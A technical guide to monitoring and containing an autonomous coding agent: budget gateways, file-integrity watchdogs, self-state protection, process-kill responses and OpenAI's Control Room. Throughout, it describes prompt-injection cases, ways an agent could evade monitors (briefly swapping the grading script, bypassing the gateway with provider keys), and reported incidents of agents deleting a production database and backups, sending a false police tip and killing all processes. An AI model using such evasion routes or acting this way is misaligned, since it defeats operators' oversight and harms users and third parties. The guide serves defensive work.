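| Step | S | P | A_node | A_ordinary | A_recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | $0 | $0 | $0 | $18.00 | $2.00 |
| Host grants $6 to the module | $0 | $0 | $6.00 | $12.00 | $2.00 |
| Gateway reserves $1.30 | $0 | $1.30 | $4.70 | $12.00 | $2.00 |
| Call settles at $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 | $5.50 | $12.00 | $2.00 |
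| Host verifies the repair | $0.50 | $0 | $0 | $17.50 | $2.00 |

Every row adds up to $20 because each step only moves credit between columns. The gateway refuses any reservation larger than the credit in the account, so no A term can fall below zero. If no call costs more than its quote (0 ≤ c ≤ q), settling a call never removes more from P than the call added, so P can't fall below zero either. S then can't exceed H, because none of the other terms is negative. If a call does cost more than its quote, this argument fails, and the gateway records a violation, blocks further calls and ends the run.

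### One-time budgets and the recovery pool

The Host divides the task into nodes and fixes their dependencies before the run. A node gets its ordinary budget only once, after the Host has verified the work it depends on. Retrying, restarting, renaming the node or making a new plan doesn't give it a second budget. This prevents an outer loop from getting around the limit by restarting an agent with a fresh set of turns.

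The size of the grant, B, is

B = (1 + ε) × max(Ŷ, q₁),

rounded up. Ŷ is an estimate of the credit that a node needs, based on earlier runs without an attack. The quote for the node's first call is q₁, and ε is a safety margin, 2% in the experiments. The estimate starts from the 95th percentile of past needs and includes a correction for how far such estimates missed on runs left out of the calculation.

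A node needs more credit than it will spend, because it must be able to cover the full quote for each call. Suppose a repair takes three calls, each quoted at $1.30 but actually costing $0.50. The repair costs $1.50 in total, but the node needs $2.30 in credit, because it has spent $1.00 before the third call and must still have $1.30 available. If the Host can't afford the full grant, it suspends ordinary work instead of granting a smaller amount.

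The recovery pool starts with R₀ = ρH, rounded down, where ρ is the share of the cap set aside for recovery. In the experiments, ρ was 10%, and all nodes shared the pool and a limit of three recovery attempts per run. The Host can use the pool when a node runs out of budget, the gateway detects a loop, or a tool fails temporarily. The Host then rebuilds the agent's context from facts it has verified and lets the agent continue. Unused reservations for recovery calls return to the pool, but neither a restart nor a successful recovery refills it. If restarts refilled the pool, an attacker could give the agent more money to waste just by causing interruptions.

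An overnight operator could treat each module with failing tests as a node and use the protected grading script to verify the repairs. The operator would first have to define the nodes and collect enough ordinary runs to estimate what each node needs.

### What the defence saved and what it cost

The experiments used 127 test tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests such as airline bookings and telecom problems. The comparison agent had the same model, tools and division into nodes as the defended agent, but no budgets, verification or recovery. Without an attack, the defence made little difference. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents completed 76% of tasks, and the defended agent used 0.2% more tokens. The table gives Qwen's results at the highest intensity of each attack.

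| Attack | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Change in tokens | Success without and with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | −22.5% | 57% and 43% |
| Oversized tool output | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −76.9% | 3 points lower with defence |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | −5.1% | 43% and 48% |

The defence reduced token use most against the attacks that raised it most. The false errors were short, and there were at most four per task, so the defence had little to cut. They raised the undefended agent's use only from about 179,000 tokens to 218,000. The pattern was similar with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where the defence cut token use by about 74% under the largest tool outputs.

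The fall in success from 57% to 43% under the heaviest padding matters more to an operator who wants finished work. The padding uses up the budget, and the gateway then interrupts tasks that the undefended agent would have completed at greater expense. Without recovery, most of the attacked tasks would have failed under strict budgets. Across all intensities, recovery raised success from 21% to 58% under padding, from 23% to 64% under oversized outputs, and from 31% to 55% under false errors. It used less than 40% of the pool in each case.

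Zhang, Xia and colleagues also found that a fixed cap can stop useful work. With a cap of $0.10, agents completed 13 of 24 tasks. When further spending depended on evidence of progress, they completed 22. The overnight operator could combine the two approaches by releasing $5 at the start and another $5 each time the number of failing tests falls, up to the fixed total of $20. An agent that makes no progress would waste at most $5, but one that needs a long investigation before its first repair may be cut off too early.

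### What a spending limit doesn't control

The guarantee in *Bounded Autonomy* assumes that nobody can bypass the gateway or compromise the Host, and the paper's experiments didn't test whether an agent could. A coding agent with a shell has more ways to try than a customer-service agent. With a provider's key, it could call the model directly, and the gateway's ledger wouldn't record the call. The operator should therefore include these keys in the search for credentials before the run, and block the agent's account from connecting to model providers except through the gateway. The $20 limit covers only model calls. An agent with credentials for a cloud service can rent servers without using any tokens, so those credentials need their own limit.

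A budget limits how much an agent does, but not which calls it makes. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, demonstrates this with Budget Race, a small formal model whose results a proof checker has verified. An agent has access to a user's calendar and a private reset code. It is meant to reply to meeting requests with the calendar, and its budget allows one sent message. An attacker's email asks for a meeting and also contains an instruction to send the reset code. The agent follows that instruction before sending the planned reply, which uses up the budget. The attacker receives the code, and the monitor then blocks the legitimate reply, correctly enforcing the one-message limit.

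In a second case, Budget First, the agent sends the calendar before it reads the email. This uses up its budget, and Dongol proves that the monitor then blocks every injected attempt to send a message. The budget in these models counts messages, not tokens, but injected and legitimate tasks can compete for money in the same way. A file in the repository could tell the overnight agent to write a long analysis of every source file, and the agent might spend the whole $20 on it before repairing any tests.

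A coding agent has to read something before it can spend its budget, so it can't follow the order used in Budget First. Giving each module its own budget at least prevents instructions hidden in one module from using up the money for all the others. The operator can also hold back a dollar for a final call in which the agent summarises its unfinished work.

Separate budgets help with ordinary mistakes too. *SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) describes a system that runs several coding agents in parallel. One agent ran the installation command for an already installed package more than 100 times and used about $15 of tokens before anyone noticed. A $20 limit on the run would not have stopped it. Carbowitz and Kumar estimate that a typical task costs $1.95, and they now recommend limiting each task to about twice the usual number of tokens, which would have stopped the agent at about $4.

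## How does it detect and reverse changes to protected files?

Before the run, the watchdog records a short fingerprint of each protected file and keeps a trusted copy where the agent can't write. It then retakes each fingerprint at regular intervals and restores the trusted copy of any file that has changed. This works for files the agent should never change, but much less well for the agent's own memory, because the agent has to update its memory to be useful and the operating system often can't distinguish a harmful update from a helpful one.

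### Fingerprints and baselines

The basic method is the one used by Tripwire, a free Unix program from Purdue University. In *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, Kim and Spafford (1993) explain that they wrote it after repeated break-ins on the internet because administrators had trouble finding all the "backdoors" that intruders left behind. Administrators could already compare each file's size, owner and modification time with a stored list, but an intruder with root access could alter a file and leave those values as they were. Tripwire therefore also stores a *hash*, a fixed-length number calculated from the file's entire contents. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different hash.

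A hash also has to be hard to forge. Someone trying one alteration after another needs about 2^(n−1) attempts on average to match an n-bit hash. On a workstation of the time, matching a 16-bit checksum of the login program took 0.42 seconds, and matching a 32-bit one took four hours. Kim and Spafford then used 130 workstations to search for a match to a 128-bit hash and had found none after several weeks and 17 million attempts. Researchers have since found weaknesses in MD5, one of Tripwire's two default functions, and current tools generally use SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes.

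The stored values form the *baseline*. An intruder who can change the baseline can defeat the scheme, so Kim and Spafford recommend keeping it on read-only media or on a server with strict login rules. They also advise creating it on a freshly installed machine with no network connection, before anyone can tamper with the files. The checking program shouldn't call helper programs such as diff, because an intruder may have replaced them.

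On the overnight server, the check works as follows:

1. Before the harness starts, the watchdog calculates the SHA-256 hash of each of the three protected files. It also records each file's owner, permissions, timestamps and inode number, which identifies the file itself and not just its name.
2. It stores this baseline, with a full copy of each file, in a directory that only its own account can write to.
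3. Every 60 seconds, it opens each protected file and calculates the hash again. It refuses to follow symbolic links, which are entries that merely point to another file.
4. If anything differs from the baseline, it alerts the operator, keeps the altered version as evidence and restores the trusted copy.

Tripwire stores no copies of the files it monitors, because copying a whole disk would have doubled the space it needed. Copies of three small files take up almost no space, and they let the operator see exactly what changed.

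The baseline needs updating whenever the operator deliberately changes a protected file, for example by adding a test to the grading script. Kim and Spafford warn against automating this step too much, because reviewing an update matters as much as reading the reports of changed files. A watchdog that accepted every new version would soon treat the agent's own changes as trusted.

### Restoring the trusted copy

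Tripwire only reports changes. Kim and Spafford chose this deliberately, and they criticise another program, ATP, that could respond to a changed file by transferring its ownership to root and blocking everyone's access. A badly written rule could accidentally lock a file this way, and an attacker could trigger the response to make a file unavailable.

Restoring three known files is less risky, but if the operator edits the watchdog's settings and forgets to update the baseline, the watchdog will undo the edit within a minute. Tripwire's users reported several cases in which the program detected unannounced changes by administrators. It also detected real intruders and, at least once, a failing disk. The watchdog should therefore send an alert with every restore. Whether the agent may continue is a separate decision, because the restore repairs only the file.

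Copying the old contents back into the existing file may not be enough. Linux checks permissions when a program opens a file, so a program that already has the file open for writing can alter it again, even if the permissions are now stricter. *Understand Filesystem Controls*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's agent sandbox software NemoClaw, describes a way around this. When NemoClaw locks a file, it replaces the file with a new one that has the same contents. A program that still has the old file open can then write only to that old file, which no longer has the protected file's name. The watchdog can restore a protected file in the same way.

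### What a check every 60 seconds misses

An agent could replace the grading script with one that passes every test, run it and put the original back within five seconds. If the watchdog checks once a minute, on a schedule unrelated to the agent's actions, the chance that a check falls within those five seconds is 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%. More frequent checks help, and hashing three small files every second would take very little computation. But some programs read a script completely before they run it, so the altered version may need to exist for only a fraction of a second.

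Timestamps reveal many of these changes afterwards. Linux updates a file's ctime, or change time, whenever its contents or attributes change, and an ordinary account can't set it. A sample report from Tripwire lists a file whose only differences from the baseline are two timestamps. A watchdog that compares ctime as well as hashes can detect that someone changed a file and changed it back. It can't determine what the altered version contained or which process wrote it.

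Kernel event notices partly fill this gap. Linux's inotify notifies a program when a file changes, and the related fanotify can also identify the process responsible. The audit system also records the account and the exact operation. With these notices, the watchdog can hash a file as soon as it changes, and it has a record of the event even if the agent has already undone the change. It should monitor directories too, because an inotify watch on a file doesn't transfer to a new file that replaces it under the same name.

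Chen, Denis and colleagues combined five sources of such records on Linux in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026). To test the combination, they had an unprivileged account write to, rename, delete and change the permissions of files in four roles. The combined sources captured all 16 cases. A watchdog can still lose notices if they arrive faster than it reads them. When this happens, inotify reports it, and the watchdog should then hash every protected file again.

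### Why it is better to refuse the write

Even an immediate notification arrives after the file has changed. By then, the harness may have loaded the altered rules, or a test run may have falsely passed. Restoring the file doesn't undo either of these, so it is better for the kernel to block the write.

Blocking every kind of change to a file is hard. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of changing an agent's memory file under five controls. The first two controls use ordinary permission bits to make the file read-only. The third is the immutable flag, which only a privileged program can remove. The fourth, AppArmor, restricts a program to the files listed in a profile written by an administrator. The fifth, Landlock, lets a process permanently give up access rights for itself and every process it starts.

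| Control on the file | Overwrite, append or truncate | Restore write permission, then overwrite | Rename another file over it | Delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only, owned by the agent | Blocked | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Read-only, owned by root | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Immutable flag | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| AppArmor | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
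| Landlock | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Read-only bits stopped three of the six changes, or four when root owned the file. The other two succeeded even with root ownership because renaming and deleting a file depend on the directory's permissions. The stronger controls blocked all six, but the test covered only one file and left out other kinds of changes. For example, an immutable flag on a file doesn't stop an agent from renaming the directory that contains it.

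The operator should try these operations from the agent's account before the run, because a control may be missing unnoticed. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*, NemoClaw applies Landlock where the kernel supports it and silently skips it on older kernels. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent system that tests its sandbox at every launch. The agent's process tries several things that should fail, such as writing a file on the host computer, and the system does not start if any succeeds.

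A hash check is still useful when the kernel blocks every write by the agent, because another process, such as a package installer running as root, might overwrite the grading script without changing its permissions. NVIDIA gives a similar reason for hashing files that NemoClaw has already locked: someone with root access could rewrite a file and then restore the correct permissions, which a permissions check alone would miss.

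### Protected files and self-state

The three controls that blocked all six changes also blocked an update that the operator had approved. This is not a drawback for a protected file, because the agent has no legitimate reason to write to it. But an agent may need to update some of its *self-state*, the stored memory, instructions and configuration that shape its later behaviour.

Suppose the overnight agent keeps a notes file, which the harness adds to the prompt at the start of each run. One night the agent correctly notes that the payment tests need a database restart first, which will save time the next night. Another night, after reading a repository file containing hidden instructions, it writes that the payment tests are unreliable and it should skip them. Both times, the same account adds a line of about the same length to the same file. If the watchdog treats every change to the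 notes as a violation, it will delete the useful line too.

| | Protected file | Self-state that the agent may update |
|---|---|---|
| Example on the overnight server | The grading script | The notes file |
| Meaning of a changed hash | A violation, or a mistake by the operator | Usually normal work |
| Best prevention | Refuse every write by the agent | Accept some updates and refuse others |
| Version to restore | The baseline | The last good version, which someone has to identify |

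Some self-state, such as the agent's rules file, belongs in the first column. The rules file shapes the agent's behaviour as much as the notes do, but the operator never allows the agent to change it. The difficult cases are the files the agent is allowed to update.

Chen and colleagues state the difficulty formally. Let L(R) be the legitimate operations on a file R, and A(R) the operations that an attacker causes the agent to perform. For a given defence, let π(x) be everything the defence receives about an operation x, such as the account, the file, the type of operation and the change in size. If some attack a in A(R) and some legitimate update ℓ in L(R) satisfy

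π(a) = π(ℓ),

the defence has to treat the two alike. It either blocks both or allows both, however cleverly it uses the information. A defence can escape this only by receiving more information, such as the text of the change or the task the agent is working on.

### Can detectors recognise a harmful update?

Chen and colleagues tested how well existing security tools handle this. They used a small version of OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent that keeps its memory and instructions in ordinary files. The agent did coding, research, system administration and general office work. They ran it 176 times to establish its normal behaviour and another 60 times to count false alarms. The agent changed its self-state in 32 of those 60 runs.

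The researchers also collected 55 attacks. In 35 of them, hostile text in a message, a file or a tool's output led the model to write harmful content that persisted. In the other 20, the researchers used the agent's account to directly delete files, replace them or change their permissions. They assume that an attacker already controls the agent's decisions but can't tamper with the monitor.

| Detector | What triggers an alarm | Attacks flagged, of those it could assess | Normal runs flagged |
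|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any difference between the files before and after the run | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | A system call that matches a rule about self-state files | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | A sequence of six system calls not seen in normal runs | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | An unusual pattern of links between processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Size and timing | A write of unusual size, or at an unusual interval | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
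| Decision tree | Rules learned from the size, timing and location of writes | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE, a free program that works much like Tripwire, flagged all 32 normal runs that changed self-state and none of the 28 that didn't. It detected change almost perfectly but couldn't tell whether the change was harmful. Detecting any change is what a watchdog needs for the grading script, but it is of little use for the notes. STIDE's perfect detection rate is even less informative, because it also raised an alarm in 26 of the 28 normal runs that left self-state unchanged.

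The size-and-timing detector compares each write with normal writes of the same type to the same file. It raises an alarm if either the change in size or the time since the previous write is at least two standard deviations from the average. An attack can easily stay below that threshold. Changing one digit in a setting doesn't change the file's size, so Chen and colleagues include edits of four bytes or fewer in their catalogue of attacks.

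The decision tree had far fewer false alarms than AIDE, but it could assess only the 23 of 55 attacks whose records included a write of measurable size. It could not assess attacks that deleted the memory file or made it unreadable, for example. It flagged 15 of the 23, or 27% of all 55 attacks. Its false-alarm rate is uncertain because the 60 normal runs were 20 tasks run three times each. The researchers put the rate between 0 and 13%.

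The number of false alarms from AIDE depends mainly on how often the agent updates its self-state. The administration agent changed about two objects per run on average, while the coding agent changed something in only nine of 60 normal runs. An operator could therefore read every change to a coding agent's memory, but doing the same for the administration agent would be tiresome. None of the detectors read the changed text, so the study did not test how well a model could judge updates from their wording.

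### Which version to restore

Once someone knows a change was harmful, restoring an earlier version is simple as long as one survives. Chen and colleagues tested this with backups under the agent's own account and under a separate one. Both worked after ordinary corruption. When the attack also targeted the backups, only those under the separate account survived. With the separate account, the researchers also recovered the exact original contents after each of eight further attacks.

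They knew in advance which backup was good, but an operator usually doesn't. Suppose the watchdog saves the agent's notes every hour, the harmful line about the payment tests appears at 2:20, and the operator discovers it at 8:00. The 7:00 backup contains the harmful line, and restoring the clean 2:00 backup deletes everything useful that the agent wrote in the next six hours.

Each restore in the main backup test lost one legitimate update, because the researchers had inserted one after the backup. In practice, the number of updates lost depends on the agent's work and on how long the harmful change goes unnoticed. The median normal run changed one self-state object, and no normal run changed more than three. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether an operator could remove a single bad change and keep the later ones. In a notes file, this may just mean deleting a line, but later notes may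 be based on the false one.

Fokou's system saves a complete copy of a file each time the agent is about to overwrite or delete it, and links the copy to that action. A user who identifies the harmful action can then restore the file as it was just before that action. By default, the system keeps 100 copies for 30 days. If it discards the oldest first, an agent that rewrites a file a hundred times could push out the last good version, so the operator should separately store at least one copy from before the run.

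### Tracing a change to the process that made it

To find the harmful action, the operator needs to know which process changed the file and what that process had read. Agent-Warden, a system by Cui and colleagues that detects processes too short-lived for polling, records this by marking processes and files. It first marks the agent's process. It then marks any process that a marked process starts, any file that a marked process writes to, and any process that reads a marked file. When a marked process ends, Agent-Warden also marks its parent.

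The marks stay with a file when someone renames it, and they can connect the agent to a change that happens outside its process tree. On the overnight server, the agent might edit a build script that one of the operator's scheduled jobs later runs as root. If that job overwrites the grading script, Agent-Warden's record would lead back to the agent's edit, while a simple notice would identify only the job. In the researchers' test, such a link still held more than a minute into the run, well after the main task had ended. Both versions of Agent-Warden reproduced the full chain of events in all 30 runs on each of two processor types.

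The test used one prepared chain of events, so it doesn't show how readable the record would be after a night with many events. The fourth rule marks a parent even though it may never have used its child's output. Agent-Warden misses writes made through memory-mapped files or through io_uring, a newer Linux interface for reading and writing. It can also lose the marks on files when the server restarts or runs short of memory.

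A record of which process changed a file doesn't show whether the change was harmful. Chen and colleagues compared 21 successful attacks with 21 normal runs of the same tasks, and could identify the changed file and the agent's process in all 42. In 13 runs of each kind, they could also check for a chain from a file the agent had read to the file it then wrote. They found one in 12 of the 13 attacks and all 13 normal runs. The record is therefore mainly useful after a person or another check has found a bad change.

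### Giving updates a separate route

Chen and colleagues conclude that an agent should need a separate decision to change self-state, not just ordinary write permission. They suggest a trusted service that makes the changes on the agent's behalf, a set phase in which updates are possible, or different permissions for different kinds of self-state. They didn't build or test any of these, but other systems already contain versions of them.

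Fokou's system, Parallax, combines a trusted service with different permissions. The agent's process has no access to files at all. It sends each proposed action to a second process, which checks the action and carries it out if it passes. The system's own files have four levels of protection, written into the compiled program so that the agent can't change them:

| Files | What the agent may do |
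|---|---|
| Identity, tool descriptions and start-up instructions | Read them |
| Working instructions and recurring tasks | Read them, and change them if a separate model approves |
| Memory and notes about the user | Read them, and change them if pattern rules and a small classifier find nothing suspicious |
| Configuration, audit log, database and a secret token | Neither read nor change them |

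Fokou tested Parallax by sending 280 harmful actions directly to the second process, as if an attacker controlled the agent completely. The default settings blocked 98.9% of them with no false alarms, and the strictest settings blocked all of them. These cases cover nine categories of attack, so the results are weak evidence of how well Parallax catches subtle changes to memory. Fokou notes that the classifier regularly mistakes harmless file writes for attacks. Operators can exempt file writes from the classifier and send them to the separate model, but by default that model can make only 100 judgments a day.

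The model also receives only the proposed action and its contents, with no information about the task. This makes it harder for hostile text elsewhere in the conversation to mislead the model, but it also prevents the model from checking whether the payment tests really are unreliable. Chen and colleagues instead suggest a detector that would use the agent's current task and the file's role. Neither study compares the two approaches.

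NemoClaw offers something closer to an update phase. NVIDIA's *Runtime Controls and Sandbox Mutability* describes a switch called shields, which locks the agent's configuration against changes from inside the sandbox. Only the operator can use it, from the host computer. The operator can lower the shields for a limited time, such as ten minutes, after which they go back up automatically. Before NemoClaw reports that the files are locked, it checks their owners, permissions, immutable flags and recorded hashes, according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Base for Lifecycle and Shields Control*.

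NemoClaw's shields are down by default, which leaves its configuration directory unlocked. NVIDIA's promotional answer *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) calls the directory immutable and hash-verified, but NVIDIA's technical documentation shows that this is true only after the operator locks it. Until then, NemoClaw doesn't enforce the hash, because the agent's account owns both the configuration and the file containing its hash, and an agent could change the configuration and update the hash to match. Once root owns the hash file and it is read-only, NemoClaw won't start if the configuration doesn't match the hash.

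Locking has the drawback that Chen and colleagues measured. It also stops an OpenClaw agent from saving anything new in its memory, skills and plugins directories, although the agent can still write session records. A lock can also preserve an earlier bad change, since the recorded hash only shows that a file has stayed the same since it was locked. If a sandbox was locked before NemoClaw recorded hashes, NVIDIA recommends rebuilding it before relying on a new hash.

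An update phase should be enough for the overnight agent's notes. The harness reads the notes only at the start of a run, so updates can wait until morning. The watchdog can keep the notes read-only, like the three protected files, while the agent writes its suggestions to a separate draft. In the morning, the operator reads the draft and accepts the correct lines. The watchdog then saves the old version and records a new hash. An agent that runs continuously for weeks can't wait for a morning review, so it would need a trusted service that accepts at least some updates by itself. That service will sometimes accept a bad update.

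## What should it do when a check fails?

The watchdog should choose its response based on how much harm the agent could do before a person can investigate, and then confirm that the response worked. For example, it should send an alert after one late heartbeat but pause the agent immediately if a grading script has changed. Most responses stop only part of what an agent has started, so the watchdog often has to combine several.

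### Six responses in order of force

| Response | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | Nothing | Everything |
| Pause the process tree | All computation by the agent's processes | Work that other services do for the agent |
| Deny model output | The model's next decision | Scripts, tests and servers that the agent has already started |
| Revoke credentials | New access to outside services | Local work, and jobs already running at those services |
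| Kill the process tree | All of the agent's local processes | Jobs that the agent has handed to other services |
| Restore and restart | Further use of damaged files | Any effects outside the server |

An alert is useful only if someone reads it in time. The operator is asleep during an overnight run, so each alert should give the failed check, the agent's last few commands and the time the watchdog will act if nobody replies.

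A pause keeps the agent's processes in memory as they were, so a person can inspect them and let them continue after a false alarm. But a paused process still uses memory, and its connection to the model provider will probably time out. It also sends no heartbeats, so systemd will kill a paused harness if it enforces the 90-second heartbeat limit. An operator who wants long pauses should therefore leave the heartbeat check to the watchdog.

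If the gateway refuses further model calls, the agent can't make new decisions, but a test suite already under way can finish. This suits an agent that has used up its budget, but it won't stop a script the agent has already started, because the script runs without the model. Some providers finish a background request even after the client has cancelled it, so the gateway should discard any reply that arrives after a stop.

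Revoking credentials takes more preparation. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarizes an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. The sponsored article gives the example of a leak at OpenCode, the maker of a coding agent, that exposed keys some customers had stored there for model providers. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in a single night. Only the issuer of a key can cancel it, so deleting the overnight agent's copy is not enough, and the account's owner may not know that the key has leaked. Before the run, the operator should list every key the agent holds and where to cancel each one. The gateway password is easier to cancel because the operator's own gateway issued it.

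Cutting off the server alone may leave other routes open. Participants in a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made this point, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. An agent with access to several connected services may still have work running in them after its server is isolated.

The watchdog can also remove one of the agent's abilities and leave the rest. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends emergency procedures that can disable functions or move a system into a safe mode. For a coding agent, that could mean read-only access to the repository. Restoring files comes last in the table because an agent that is still running could damage them again.

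### Stopping every process

Linux has different signals for pausing a process, asking it to finish and ending it by force.

| Signal | Effect | Can the program prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| SIGSTOP | Pauses the process until another signal, SIGCONT, resumes it | No |
| SIGTERM | Asks the process to end, which gives it time to save its files | Yes, by handling or ignoring the signal |
| SIGKILL | Ends the process without letting it clean up | No |

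The watchdog usually sends SIGTERM, waits perhaps 20 seconds, and sends SIGKILL to any processes that remain. A healthy harness can use the wait to save its session. If there are signs of tampering, the watchdog should skip the wait, because during it the agent's processes can still do anything they could do before.

A signal to the harness alone leaves its children running, as Muku found. Signalling the processes one at a time is unreliable because a process the watchdog hasn't reached yet can start new ones. A control group solves this. When the watchdog writes a 1 to the group's cgroup.freeze file, the kernel pauses every process in the group. Writing a 1 to cgroup.kill, which Linux has offered since 2021, kills them all, including any that start in the meantime. Root normally owns these files, so the watchdog needs permission either to write to them or to have systemd stop the service.

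The watchdog must never send a kill signal to process number −1, because with CAP_KILL the signal would end almost everything on the server. IT Brief New Zealand reports a case from OpenAI in which a model found many stuck processes and hanging commands and tried to do the same by sending SIGKILL to every process it was allowed to end, but the command timed out before it ran.

A successful kill call means only that the kernel accepted the signal. A process waiting for a broken disk or network drive may survive until the wait ends. The harness's report that a task has stopped can also be wrong, as Li and colleagues found. The watchdog should instead read the group's cgroup.events file, where "populated 0" means no live process remains. It should then look for containers and scheduled jobs that the agent created, since these run outside the group. If something is still running after 30 seconds,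 the watchdog should block the agent's network access and wake the operator.

### Actions that nobody can recall

None of these responses can undo what an agent has already done. In May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database along with its backups. Killing the agent a second later would not have restored the data. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a person's confirmation.

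Messages can be just as hard to take back. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody noticed for 72 days (TechRadar, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*). By the time anyone did, the process that sent it had presumably long since ended.

For actions like these, the operator needs a safeguard that works before the action takes effect. A gateway could hold each outgoing email in a queue, for example, so that the watchdog can delete it after an alarm. The delay has to be longer than

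time to detect + time to decide + time to stop.

If the watchdog checks every minute and acts by itself within seconds, a two-minute queue is enough. If a person has to decide, the queue may need to be hours long. The overnight agent only repairs tests, so the simplest choice is to give it no way to send email, publish packages or delete anything outside its own repository.

### Responses for the overnight agent

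The table applies these responses to the four checks. The times and amounts suit this example and would differ elsewhere.

| Failed check | First response | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness: the harness has crashed | Kill any leftover processes and restart | After three restarts, leave the agent off and alert |
| Liveness: no heartbeat for 90 seconds, or no new step for 10 minutes | Alert, and record what the agent was doing | After 10 more minutes, kill the process tree and restart |
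| Progress: no new test result for 45 minutes, and a judge model finds the agent stuck | Prompt the agent to try another approach | Deny model output until morning |
| Resources: memory above 7 GiB | Alert, and save uncommitted work | At 8 GiB, the kernel kills a process in the group |
| Budget: $16 spent | Alert | At $20, the gateway refuses calls, and the watchdog stops the service once the current tests finish |
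| File integrity: a protected file has changed | Pause the process tree, keep the altered file as evidence and restore the trusted copy | Keep the agent paused until a person has found the cause, and revoke its credentials if the change looks deliberate |

A failed file check gets the strictest response because file permissions should already have blocked the change. If a protected file changes, either the operator edited it and forgot to update the baseline, or a safeguard has failed in a way nobody understands yet. Pausing limits the damage if a safeguard has failed and does little harm if the operator made the edit.

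The milder response makes sense for a stalled agent because the gateway already caps the money a loop can waste, and the agent may still recover. The 10-minute wait after a missing heartbeat gives a slow model call time to finish.

### Restarts without a fresh budget

A restart fixes many crashes, but it can also repeat a failure indefinitely. By default, systemd stops trying after five starts within ten seconds, which catches a program that fails immediately. But a harness that crashes after two minutes never reaches that limit and could start about 240 times in eight hours. On the overnight server, the operator could allow four starts in eight hours (the first start and three restarts), with a longer pause before each restart.

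How the watchdog stops the agent affects whether it stays stopped. If the service file configures systemd to restart the harness after a failure, and the watchdog kills the harness directly with SIGKILL, systemd treats that as a failure and restarts it. If the watchdog stops the service through systemd instead, the service stays off. The watchdog should kill the harness directly only to restart it, or when systemd doesn't respond.

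A restart must not reset the budget. If the harness counted its own spending and began at zero each time, four starts would allow $80 of spending under a $20 limit, and a fault that caused crashes would also increase the budget. The gateway should hold the balance because it keeps running when the harness crashes. An agent that has spent $13 before a crash then has $7 left afterwards. *Bounded Autonomy* applies the same rule to its recovery pool. The restart count and the time limit for the whole run must also carry over after a restart.

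Whether and how to restart the agent depends on the failure. After a crash, the harness can usually reload the session and continue. After a loop, reloading the same history may cause the model to loop again, so it is better to start a fresh session with a short list of verified facts. After a change to a protected file, no automatic restart is safe, because the text or fault that caused the change may still be in the repository.

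A restarted agent may also repeat an action whose result it never received. If the harness stopped just after asking an outside service to create a test account, the agent may create a second one. The gateway can prevent this by giving each request a unique number and refusing to send two requests with the same number, if the harness saves the number before sending the request.

### OpenAI's Control Room

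The largest published example of denying model output is Control Room, a system that OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026. It covers the company's research infrastructure, where models train, take tests and process data. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's own post, describes the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment. The job's code registers with Control Room, names an approved safety case (a written argument that the job is safe enough to run) and receives a job identifier.
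2. The job attaches this identifier to every request for model output. The request goes to an inference engine, the system that runs the model.
3. Before it fulfils a request, the engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to run.
4. If it does, the model generates its reply and the engine returns it to the job.
5. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped. The job's own code keeps running and may send more requests.
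6. At the next check, Control Room denies permission, the engine refuses the request and the model's output ends.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds. Control Room answers so many permission checks that OpenAI added a cache of recent answers, and an engine can briefly keep using a stored permission after the stop order. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay. The accounting agent in Mandiant's report, which spent about $14 a second, would spend $490 in 35 seconds. The overnight server has only one agent, so its gateway can check a stop flag before every call and doesn't need a cache.

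Control Room *fails closed*, meaning the engines deny all requests if the service becomes unavailable. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models at the time of the announcement, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days. The design prevents an attacker or an agent from escaping control by crashing the service. However, an ordinary fault in Control Room can also halt all of that research, so the service has to be very reliable.

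*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI placed the check in the inference engines because it can't rely on the code of each job. Many teams write research jobs and change them often, so a stop mechanism inside them could easily break or go missing. The inference layer has far fewer code paths, and they are uniform. The same reasoning favours a gateway over a budget check inside the harness. Since one identifier covers all the engines a job uses, a single order can also stop a whole team of agents.

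The check can't stop a model that someone runs outside the system, because that model runs without requesting permission. The Insider reports that OpenAI continuously searches for such models. The check also doesn't stop code that an agent has already started, as on the overnight server. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room, how many false alerts led to a stop, or any independent test of the 35-second figure.

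### Two and a half hours from alert to stop

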